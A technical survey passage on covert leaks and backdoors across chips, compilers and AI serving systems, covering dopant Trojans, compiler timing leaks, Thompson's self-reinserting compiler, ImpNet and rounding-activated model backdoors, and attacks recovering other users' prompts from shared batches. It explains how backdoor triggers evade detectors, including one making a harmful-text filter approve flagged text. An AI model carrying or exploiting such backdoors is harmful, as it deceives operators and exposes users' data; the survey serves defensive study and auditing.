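A Trojan can be added without changing the shape of a circuit. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how it conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that changing only the type of doping can make an inverter always output 1. One of its two transistors becomes a permanent connection to the power supply, and the other loses its connection to ground. The wiring and the outlines of the transistors stay the same.

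They applied this idea to the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage encrypts a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key, both of which should be random. The Trojan fixes the whole key and all but 32 bits of the counter. The output still passes a standard set of statistical tests, but an attacker with an ordinary computer can try all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) remaining possibilities.

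For security reasons, the design allows functional testing only through a built-in self-test, which reduces 512 bits of output to a short checksum. Different outputs can have the same checksum, so an attacker can choose constants that let the Trojan pass the test.

The second Trojan changed the power consumption of just two gates in an encryption circuit. For two of the eight possible inputs, an altered gate used about 1.8 times as much energy as before. The circuit still produced correct results, but anyone who knew about the change could work out the key by measuring the power. An auditor who didn't know about it could mistake the leak for an accidental side channel.

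Becker and colleagues expected microscopes to have great difficulty detecting altered doping. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish all four relevant combinations of doping. The beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface, and the doping determines how quickly each contact can draw replacements from the silicon below. Contacts that draw them quickly look bright, and the others look dark.

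The test chip was made with an old 180-nanometre process, and the method can require up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a metal layer. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* shows that doping contrast is also visible in a commercial Opteron processor, but the work was not a search for Trojans. Dorschel and colleagues think it would be expensive and difficult to get consistently good images of the doping across a whole chip.

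Companies can also use doping to hide legitimate designs from competitors, and the circuits on Sugawara's test chip were hidden this way. Sugawara and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Trojan detection, because anything that makes a circuit harder to copy also makes it harder to inspect.

### Has anyone found a real one?

In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that all known hardware Trojans came from academic research. No case in a commercial chip appears to have been publicly confirmed since, though there have been disputed claims.

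In 2012, two researchers in Britain reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing a way to bypass customers' security and said the chip had an internal test facility. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server circuit boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Chinese authorities have raised suspicions about Nvidia's H20.

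The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that Trojans are rare, because few outsiders have the layouts needed to look for them. Becker and colleagues think the hardest part for an attacker is probably understanding the design and test procedure well enough to place a Trojan where it will be useful and still pass the tests. That would be much easier for an insider at the company that designed the chip.

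## Compilers that add leaks or hidden behaviour

A compiler turns source code into the instructions that a chip runs. An auditor who checks only the source code can miss a change made during compilation, just as one who checks only a chip's layout file can miss a change made at the factory. A compiler can add a timing leak by accident while making a program faster. An attacker can also use a compiler to plant behaviour that is not in the source code, and in AI models this has worked even with unmodified compilers.

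### How an optimisation becomes a leak

Cryptographers try to write constant-time code, which performs the same operations and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. Suppose a program has to choose between x and y according to a secret bit. The obvious version is:

```
if (bit) result = x
else     result = y
```

The processor takes a different path for each value of the bit, and an attacker may be able to tell the paths apart by timing. The constant-time version has no branch:

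```
mask   = 0 - bit
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. With x = 1100, y = 1010 and a bit of 1, the mask is 1111. The first half of the formula gives 1100, the second gives 0000, and the result is 1100. With a bit of 0, the processor carries out the same steps and gets 1010.

A compiler may replace one version with the other because both always give the same result and the C standard doesn't govern how long a program takes. LLVM, the open-source framework behind the Clang compiler, often rewrites the mask as a single "select" operation, which chooses between two values. On 64-bit x86 processors, the select can become a conditional move, an instruction that takes the same time whichever value it chooses. In other cases it becomes a branch, which reintroduces the leak.

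In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) found such a case in HACL*, an encryption library whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, three versions of LLVM turned a masked choice into branches at every optimisation setting except off. On some Arm and MIPS processors, LLVM loaded only the chosen value from memory, so the address depended on the secret.

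A similar change exposed keys in the reference version of Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Purnal reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that Clang versions 15 to 18 added a branch that depends on a secret bit. The entry *CVE-2024-36405* in OSV, a database of software flaws, describes a demonstration attack that recovered an entire secret key in about ten minutes using only timing measurements on the same machine.

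Several optimisations can cause the same leak. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, examined a loop in the BearSSL library that reads every entry of a table and uses a mask to keep only the one it needs. They turned off Clang's optimisations one after another:

| Optimisations turned off | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A branch skips the copying step for every entry except the secret one |
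| Loop unswitching (moving a condition out of a loop) | A branch appears in the part of the loop that handles several values at once |
| Also vectorisation (handling several values at once) | A branch replaces a conditional move in the ordinary loop |
| Also the conversion of conditional moves into branches | No secret-dependent branch |

Vectorisation had the opposite effect in Kyber, where Purnal found that two common optimisation settings produced the leak only with vectorisation turned off. A programmer who turned it off to protect BearSSL could therefore have exposed Kyber, unless they also turned off the conversion of conditional moves.

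### How often compilers add leaks

Schneider and colleagues compiled eight encryption libraries with more than 20 versions of GCC and LLVM, at up to seven optimisation levels and for six types of processor. They ran the programs in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the branches taken and the memory addresses accessed. After filtering out leaks already present in the source code, they found a secret-dependent branch in 429 of 5,716 programs (7.5%) and a secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%), with leaks in five of the eight libraries.

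LLVM rewrote masks more aggressively than GCC, and the number of leaks it added rose sharply from version 12 onwards. Turning off optimisation reduced the leaks, but GCC still added one to the Botan library on MIPS and 32-bit x86 processors. Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on the processors in most current computers and phones.

The percentages don't show how likely a typical user is to have a leaky program, because the sample gives old compilers and less common processors the same weight as popular ones. The researchers also recorded only eight runs of each algorithm, so they probably missed some leaks.

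Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, tested a wider range of compilers. In one comparison, GCC, Clang and the compilers distributed by Intel and AMD each produced between 42 and 52 constant-time violations at every optimisation level, though many of these came from the source code. In tests of short pieces of code, the source was a poor guide to whether the compiled program would leak. A third of the samples that looked constant-time in C leaked once compiled, and 56% of those that looked leaky became constant-time.

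Geimer and Maurice found that turning off a few optimisations removed every leak the compilers had added to the constant-time code in their tests. This change slowed BearSSL by 3.3% on average with Clang and by 0.4% with GCC. They warn that other optimisations may cause leaks that their examples didn't reveal.

Programmers could also tell the compiler which choices must stay constant-time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new LLVM function that does this. In early tests, the function preserved constant-time behaviour at every optimisation level, but it protects only code that programmers have changed to use it. Its developers were still revising the version for 64-bit Arm processors in May 2026, according to Alexandre's *Native ct.select support for ARM64* (2026).

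### Testing the compiled program with a t-test

An auditor can look for a timing leak without knowing anything about the compiler. Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede (2016), in *Dude, is my code constant time?*, presented a small tool called dudect that runs a program many times on two classes of input, such as one fixed value and a series of random ones. If the program is constant-time, both classes should take equally long on average. The tool compares them with Welch's t-test:

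t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average time for a class, s its standard deviation and n the number of runs. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the averages would vary through noise alone. Auditors often treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of a leak. When there is no leak, a single test with many runs has about a seven in a million chance of producing such a value.

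Suppose the first class takes 1,002 clock cycles on average and the second takes 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50 in each. With 1,000 runs per class, the denominator is √(2.5 + 2.5), or about 2.24, and t is 2 / 2.24 = 0.9, so the auditor can't distinguish the leak from noise. With 100,000 runs per class, the denominator falls to 0.224 and t rises to 8.9, which is strong evidence of a leak. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

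In tests of real programs by Reparaz and colleagues, a password check that used C's standard comparison function reached a t value of 1,271 after 370,000 measurements. For a version of the Curve25519 encryption method with a deliberate leak, t was only 0.36 after about 10,000 measurements but reached 8.22 after about 20,000. For a constant-time comparison, t was still below 3 after 70 million measurements.

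Passing the test doesn't prove a program is safe. The auditor may have chosen two classes that happen to take equally long, while a third would take longer. The test also compares only averages. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) therefore combines it with measures such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the full distributions of times. Gerlach and colleagues point out that reads from a small table may cause no measurable delay because most of the table stays in the cache. They follow the timing test with tools that trace the program's branches and memory accesses.

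Dudect can also raise false alarms. *SILENT* (2025) notes that it repeats its test until it gets a positive result. An auditor who ran 100,000 independent tests on leak-free programs with a t threshold of 4.5 would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm. Dudect reduces this risk by reporting that a program is probably not constant-time only when t exceeds 10.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

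Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deliberate attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It relies on the fact that people usually compile a new version of a compiler with an existing one. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
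2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and restores the original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains the attack. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source gets another infected compiler, because the infected one does the rebuilding.

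David Wheeler developed a check called diverse double-compiling, which he set out at length in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). It needs a second compiler that does not contain the same attack. Let S be the source code of the suspect compiler and A the installed program. The auditor first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S, and then takes three more steps:

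1. Compile S with the second compiler. The result, B, contains different instructions from A, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as S describes.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is an accurate translation of S, then A and B must produce the same output from the same input, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's attack, C does not contain it, and the two files differ.

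The check works only if the auditor has the complete source code and the second compiler can compile it. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, since even a harmless difference, such as a date stored in the file, would cause a mismatch. The second compiler may have faults, or even unrelated backdoors, as long as it translates S correctly. The computer and the software that compares the files must also be trustworthy.

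A match proves that the compiler binary corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless.

### ImpNet

Compilers for AI models turn a trained model into a faster version for particular hardware. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a model that has none. They used TVM, a popular open-source compiler. An attacker could distribute a compiled model or a ready-made compiler, or contribute malicious code to an existing compiler project.

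A model inside the compiler is a graph of calculations, and ImpNet adds a detector to it. The detector's output, Q, is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The compiled model then returns

output = (1 − Q) × normal output + Q × attacker's output.

Without the trigger, the model gives exactly its normal answer. With the trigger, the attack always succeeded.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition, such as 1001, in which a word appears, then two other words, then the first word again. The researchers hid a longer pattern in the spacing of the word "and", and also in blank braille characters that look like spaces. In one demonstration, the trigger made a filter for harmful text approve a passage that it otherwise flagged.

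The image trigger contains 300 bits, so nobody could find it by trying random images. The text trigger doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but it has only 22 bits. A tester who knew its style and length could probably try all of the roughly 4.2 million possible patterns.

Most existing defences miss ImpNet because they examine the training data or the model before the compiler inserts the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues suggest two partial defences. Users could add noise to every input, which disrupts the trigger but makes the model less accurate, or run each input with and without noise and compare the answers, which takes more computing power. They also advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

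### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

ImpNet requires a malicious compiler, but the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) works with an uncompromised one. The attacker publishes a model whose backdoor trigger has no effect until a user compiles the model.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each number, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a computer kept three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would be 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would be 101. AI compilers rearrange and merge calculations to save time. In one small example, TVM replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal but can round differently.

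These differences are normally harmless. Chen and colleagues compiled three ordinary image-recognition models and gave each 100 images. The compiled models' outputs always differed slightly from the originals', by less than about one part in a million, but the models chose the same labels.

To turn such a difference into a backdoor, the researchers split a model at its first activation layer, a step that typically replaces negative numbers with zero. They then did three things:

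1. They designed a trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image, that makes the first part of the model produce unusually large values.
2. They searched for a threshold that only the compiled model exceeds, and only when the trigger is present. They built this threshold into the activation layer.
3. They retrained the rest of the model to choose the attacker's label if a value passes the threshold, and to behave normally otherwise.

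Suppose the threshold is 1.000002 and one value in the model behaves as follows:

| Model and image | Value before the layer | Value minus threshold | Value after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 0.4 | Negative | 0 |
| Compiled, no trigger | 0.4 | Negative | 0 |
| Original, trigger | 1.000001 | −0.000001 | 0 |
| Compiled, trigger | 1.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Only the last case sends a signal to the rest of the model. The signal is tiny, but the attacker has trained the later layers to respond to it.

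The team tested six image-recognition models, three compilers and two hardware platforms, an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU. The study calls the compilers commercial, although all three are open source. Before compilation, images with the trigger received the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would predict, which was roughly 10% of the time for models with ten labels. After compilation, the attack almost always worked:

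| Compiler | Success on the Intel processor | Success on the Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's compiler | 96.64–100% | 96.65–100% |
| TVM | 99.94–100% | 96.76–100% |
| ONNX Runtime | 99.94–100% | 96.85–100% |

The study's summary reports a 100% success rate, which is true of many of the combinations but not all. On images without the trigger, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't expose the attack. Before compilation, four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the models scores similar to those of clean models.

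The researchers also reached a 100% success rate with Nvidia's TensorRT compiler, but on only one small model. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers could also make the backdoor work in only one configuration. One model gave the attacker's label 99.79% of the time when compiled with PyTorch's compiler for the GPU, but only about as often as chance in the other five configurations. A user who tests a model on a CPU and then deploys it on a GPU would miss this backdoor.

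Further training weakens the backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. On one model, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 24%, compared with 10% for a clean model. Existing methods for verifying AI compilers don't help much either, because they check for logical errors rather than rounding differences.

### The 100 most-downloaded models

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They compiled the 100 most-downloaded models in their study from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, leaving the models unmodified and using PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. One of the models had more than 220 million downloads.

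For each model, the researchers adjusted images until the two highest-scoring labels were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could reverse their order. When compilation changed an image's label, they kept replacing the least important pixels with random values as long as compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time. The remaining pixels were the trigger. They found triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

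The result shows that compilation can change a model's decisions in a repeatable way, even when nobody intended it. It is not evidence that 31 popular models contain deliberate backdoors. The triggers are relatively large, and the method starts from images that are already close to the model's decision boundary. An attacker would also have less control than with a planted backdoor, which produces a label chosen in advance.

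### When altered behaviour becomes an information channel

Under noninterference, a channel exists only if what the attacker observes depends on another party's secret. An attacker who submits an image with a trigger and gets the wrong label has changed the model's behaviour but learned nothing about anyone else's data, so the wrong label is not in itself a leak.

The timing leaks in Kyber and BearSSL meet this condition directly, because the delays depend on a secret. Thompson's backdoor meets it indirectly, by letting the attacker log in and read files. A backdoor in an AI model can meet it in several ways. If a company uses a model to stop confidential text from leaving its network, a trigger that makes the model approve the text opens a covert channel. A malicious compiler could also insert code that copies data between requests in the same batch.

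Even the backdoor that Chen and colleagues restricted to one configuration reveals a little about the operator's system, because someone who submits images with the trigger can tell from the labels whether the operator used PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It does not reveal the contents of other users' requests.

### What closed compilers prevent

Geimer and Maurice could trace leaks to particular optimisations because GCC and LLVM let them inspect the program after each step. Nvidia's compiler produces PTX, a documented intermediate language, and a closed translator then turns the PTX into GPU instructions. An auditor who finds no secret-dependent branch in the PTX can't assume the translator won't add one. Without the translator's source code, auditors can't use diverse double-compiling, and nobody outside Nvidia can rule out hidden code that runs only for a particular program or input.

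The auditor can still examine the finished machine code, as Gu and colleagues did with Nvidia's libraries. But Schneider and colleagues' method would be difficult to apply, because it needs an emulator for the GPU's proprietary instructions.

An auditor can run a t-test without an emulator by timing a compute kernel on the GPU with two classes of input. This can detect a leak whichever stage of the compiler caused it. Compiling the same source with two compiler versions can provide further evidence. If only one program leaks, the difference must come from the compiler.

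For AI models, the auditor can compare the compiled model's outputs with the original's. The comparison must use the same compiler version, settings and type of GPU that the operator will use, because a backdoor may be active in only one configuration. It can expose common errors and large changes in behaviour, but it is very unlikely to find a trigger as specific as ImpNet's.

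## Leaks between users whose requests are processed in one batch

One user's request can affect another's answer even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. AI services usually run several users' requests through a model in one batch, and some common ways of saving time or memory mix the users' data.

Batching makes a GPU much more productive. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. If it handles ten requests at once, it can read each weight once and use it ten times. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 845 tokens a second with ten requests running and 931 with eleven. The eleventh request didn't slow the others down, as each still got about 85 tokens a second.

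The requests should still have no effect on one another's results. This is noninterference, with the other users' requests as the secret data.

### One scale for the whole batch

Running a conventional language model with dynamic quantization can let one user's data affect another's output. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that such an effect is essentially impossible in a conventional model, which is true of the model's mathematics but not of every way of running it.

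Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. The software divides each number by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by the scale again when it needs the value. A model's weights don't change, so the operator can choose their scales in advance. Its intermediate values differ for every request, and dynamic quantization sets their scale while the model is running. This is risky when a single scale covers the whole batch.

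Take a simple 8-bit format that stores whole numbers from −127 to 127, with a scale equal to the largest value in the batch divided by 127. One user has the value 1.03. The result depends on whether the largest value in the batch is 2 or another user's 20:

| | Largest value is 2 | Largest value is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.0157 | 0.157 |
| 1.03 divided by the scale | 65.4 | 6.54 |
| Stored number | 65 | 7 |
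| Value read back | 1.02 | 1.10 |

The first user's request is the same in both cases, but the model continues with a different number. One quantization error reveals very little about the other user, but a model can quantize at many layers, and the errors carry through to the final output. Different tokens from the other user therefore usually change that output in different ways.

Giving each token its own scale removes this leak. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also more accurate, and can be faster on a GPU because the multiprocessors don't have to exchange results to find a single maximum. Most software for serving language models already uses per-token scales for 8-bit whole numbers. But *Quantamination* found that a shared scale was still the default in vLLM when it converts values to 8-bit floating-point numbers at run time, and in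 the dynamic quantization functions of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. A shared scale was optional in SGLang, another popular serving program.

### Recovering another user's tokens

Foerster and colleagues used the leak to recover text. Once a model has read the prompts, each pass handles one new token per request. In their experiments, the batch contained one request from the attacker and one from the victim. The attack recovers each of the victim's tokens in three steps:

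1. The attacker notes the log probability of the most likely next token in their own answer, a number that many services report.
2. On a private copy of the model, the attacker repeats the calculation with a guess in place of the victim's token, trying the most plausible guesses first.
3. If the log probability matches to within one millionth, the attacker accepts the guess and moves on to the next token.

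The attacker observes the real service only once per token and makes all the guesses on the private copy. The researchers tried this on three small models with secret texts of up to 20 tokens, and stopped any run that took more than four hours:

| Model | Source of the secret text | Runs finished, out of 100 | Tokens correct in finished runs | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
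| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

TinyStories-1M was trained only on children's stories, so it ranked guesses poorly for other kinds of text, and most runs on such text timed out. Foerster and colleagues expect this to matter less in practice, because the model itself generates the victim's answer and so assigns it high probability.

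The leak is much more useful for confirming guesses than for revealing something the attacker hasn't thought of. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, the attacker could identify the exact picture the victim had submitted if it was among 10,000 candidates. When the researchers removed that picture from the candidates, the attacker could tell which digit it showed only 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

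A commercial service would be a harder target. The largest language model in the experiments had 135 million parameters, and all the tests of text recovery ran on Intel processors, not GPUs. With a larger batch, the attacker would have to fill all the other places in it or account for the effects of several other users' requests. The private copy also has to reproduce the service's numbers almost exactly. When the researchers sent the same prompt 20 times to a Llama model through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosting companies, the log probabilities varied between attempts. They could not determine whether the cause was different hardware, the provider's settings or something else.

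### Competing for places in an expert

A mixture-of-experts model has several sub-networks, called experts, in each of certain layers, and saves a lot of computation by using only some of them for each token. To keep the experts equally busy, some designs limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch. Tokens over the limit skip that expert, so one user's tokens can displace another's. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a small experiment that an attacker could use this to change the model's output for another user.

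Yona and colleagues went further and recovered the other user's prompt. They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert scores all the tokens in the batch and accepts the K with the highest scores:

K = B × L × γ / N.

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, L the length of each request in tokens, N the number of experts, and γ the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert has room for 160 tokens.

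The attacker fills an expert with high-scoring tokens until only one place is left. Two tokens compete for it, one from the victim's prompt and one that the attacker has submitted as a guess. If the guess and the text before it match the victim's prompt, the scores are equal and the software gives the place to whichever token comes first in the batch. Otherwise, the token with the higher score gets the place regardless of order. The attacker therefore submits the batch twice, with the order of the two requests reversed. If the guess gets the place only when it comes first, it was correct.

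This method recovered 4,833 of 4,838 secret characters, but under very favourable conditions. The attacker controlled the order of the batch, had a copy of the model, and could have the victim's prompt processed about 100 times for each character. The secrets were common English words, so there were only 27 possible characters, including the space. Yona and colleagues used just the first two layers of the Mixtral model, switched it to expert-choice routing, and rounded some numbers to make ties more likely.

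The attacker also has to work out which experts processed the guess. With two layers of eight experts there are 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations, and each further layer multiplies the number by 256. Yona and colleagues considered the attack infeasible against real systems in 2024, though they listed several ways to make it more efficient. An operator can prevent it by letting tokens compete only with others from the same user. Adding randomness, for example to the order of the batch, would make the attack less reliable but would still mix different users' data.

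### Arithmetic that depends on the batch size

The size of a batch can change a user's answer even when requests don't share a scale and their tokens don't compete. This happens because batch size can change the order in which the same numbers are added, and rounding then makes the sum slightly different. Chen and colleagues exploited the same rounding effect in their compiler backdoors.

A compute kernel often has to add up thousands of numbers for each request. If the batch is large, the kernel can keep the whole GPU busy by assigning each request's sum to a single multiprocessor. If the batch is small, this would leave many multiprocessors idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts and combines them at the end. The order of addition therefore changes with the number of requests. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows that this can also happen in AI-written code, with an example kernel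 that uses the batch size to decide how many parts to create.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported how much difference this makes. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with the temperature set to zero. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so it should always give the same answer, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had reversed the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and each later token depended on that choice.

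Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. For example, a kernel combining 1,000 entries always divides them into three parts of 256 and one of 232, even if a different division would be faster. According to *CoRun* (2026), the drawback is that such a kernel still splits its sums at a batch size of four, when there is already enough work to keep the processor busy, and then needs an unnecessary step to combine the parts.

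The slowdown varies a great deal. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds and an improved one 42, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. Gond and colleagues found that a server producing 931 tokens a second for eleven requests produced only 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer, because all eleven then had to use the slower kernels. They propose using the fast kernels first, then recalculating the tokens in groups of fixed size and correcting any that differ, but only for the requests that need repeatable answers.

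vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant kernels, according to vLLM's *batch invariance* and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Operators have to turn them on in vLLM, and Gond and colleagues think they are mostly used for debugging and verification.

Thinking Machines Lab says that the differences do not come from information leaking between requests. Gond and colleagues agree that the differences depend on how the GPU adds up a token's own numbers, not on the values in other users' requests. So a user might learn something about how busy the server is, but not what other users are writing. This still violates noninterference if other users' activity is supposed to be secret. A sender could also try to create a covert channel by varying the server's load. Neither group tested this, because both were studying how to make answers repeatable.

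This variation probably also hides other leaks. An attacker trying to detect a shared quantization scale has to distinguish its effect from that of changes in the order of addition. If an operator installed batch-invariant kernels but kept the shared scale, some of this noise would disappear and the leak would be easier to read.

### Altering a model so that it copies data

The leaks described so far are accidents. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind showed that someone could also add one on purpose. They altered the model graph, the list of operations in a model and the connections between them. ImpNet also adds operations to a graph, but it changes only the answer to the attacker's own request, while this backdoor reaches the answers to other users' requests.

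The attacker could be anyone who can change the graph before a company starts using the model, such as an employee or a dishonest hosting provider. Küchler and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from third parties who convert popular models to other formats and republish them on sites such as Hugging Face. The attacker later uses the service like any other customer.

In the added part, a detector checks whether a prompt begins with a secret phrase. If it does, a few ordinary data-moving operations copy results from one position in the batch to another. Depending on how the attacker has connected these operations, either the attacker receives the victim's answer or the victim receives the attacker's. Both attacks work every time because the model simply copies the data. The attacker usually can't choose the victim, who could be anyone with a request in the same batch.

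Copying the answer doesn't reveal the prompt, so the researchers built a third version that pushes the model's internal values in a direction that makes it repeat the user's prompt at the start of its answer. With the best choice of layer, this worked 93% of the time on Gemma-2B, 100% on Qwen2-VL-2B and 99% on Apertus-8B. The unaltered models repeated the prompt 5% to 8% of the time.

As with ImpNet, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trigger. Manual inspection is also difficult, because the two copying attacks together added 19 operations to a version of Gemma that already had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

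### How the checker proves isolation

Küchler and colleagues also wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that can prove that a model graph keeps users' data separate. It works on files in ONNX, an open format for model graphs, and labels each number in the model with the users whose data may have influenced it.

A complete list of users for every number would take up too much memory. The checker needs to know only whether a number depends on nobody, on one user or on several, so it stores the lowest and highest user numbers involved. If an operation combines values with the labels (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the result gets the label

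(min(a₁, a₂), max(b₁, b₂)).

Weights don't belong to any user and have the label (∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. Applied to the quantization example, the rule gives:

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| User 1's value, 1.03 | (1, 1) |
| User 2's value, 20 | (2, 2) |
| User 1's value multiplied by a weight | (1, 1) |
| Largest value in the batch, and the scale calculated from it | (1, 2) |
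| User 1's value after quantization | (1, 2) |

If the two numbers in a label differ, data from more than one user may have influenced the value. Combining that value with others can't make the numbers equal again, because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise. At the end, the checker requires every value in user 1's answer to have the label (1, 1), every value in user 2's to have (2, 2), and so on, so it would also detect a model that swapped two users' answers without mixing them.

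Each type of operation needs its own rule for labelling its output. Addition gives the result the labels of both numbers, and matrix multiplication gives each result the labels of all the numbers that contribute to it. Operations that only rearrange data rearrange the labels in the same way. The hardest cases are operations that use one value to decide where to read or write another. For instance, if a model picks a position at random, the checker has to allow for every possible position, including another user's.

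The labels depend on the structure of the graph, not on what users write, so a single analysis covers every possible request of a given size, including one with a secret phrase nobody would think to test. Such a proof is hard to get for ordinary software because the data can determine which instructions run next, but model graphs have few such branches.

The checker can raise false alarms. If a model multiplied user 2's value by zero and added the result to user 1's value, the basic rule would label the sum as mixed, even though user 2's data could not affect it.

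### A survey of public models

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They selected 519 repositories with suitable licences, which contained 1,680 different model files and about a terabyte of data.

| Result | Model files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks within a batch | 361 | 21% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 63% |

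The leaks were all unintended and had the same cause, a standard ONNX operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear. It calculates its scale from the lowest and highest values in all the data it receives, including every user's data in the batch. Küchler and colleagues thought in 2025 that this might be difficult to exploit. The following year, Foerster and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on that study, published their attack on the same type of leak.

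The checker reached a verdict on fewer than two-fifths of the files. A verdict required the file to pass a general validity test and the checker to have a rule for every operation in the model. The researchers also had to fix the size of every piece of data in the graph and identify which inputs and outputs belonged to different users. A file without a verdict may be safe, and some models may not support batches. But a company that wanted to use only proven models would have had to reject most of this collection or extend the checker.

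Speed was not a serious obstacle. The most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check on a rented server with 32 virtual processors, and the operator has to check each model only once per input size.

The survey doesn't show how common such leaks are in commercial services. The sample was chosen to include 8-bit versions, which are the ones likely to use dynamic quantization, and large services generally use software other than ONNX.

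### What the proof leaves unchecked

A proof applies only to the input sizes that the checker analysed. An attacker could design a backdoor that works only on batches of seven, for example, so an operator has to check every size the service will use. Because each proof fixes the batch size, it also doesn't cover rounding changes that occur when the size varies.

The proof also doesn't cover the serving software. Küchler and colleagues assume that this software returns each answer to the right person and keeps stored data from earlier tokens separate. They also assume that a user's position in the batch and the length of the data reveal nothing secret. Serving software can introduce a leak into a model that has passed the check. If an operator tells vLLM to convert values to 8-bit floating-point numbers at run time, that setting adds the shared scale, which isn't in the original model file.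 The checker can't analyse models that build their graph while running.

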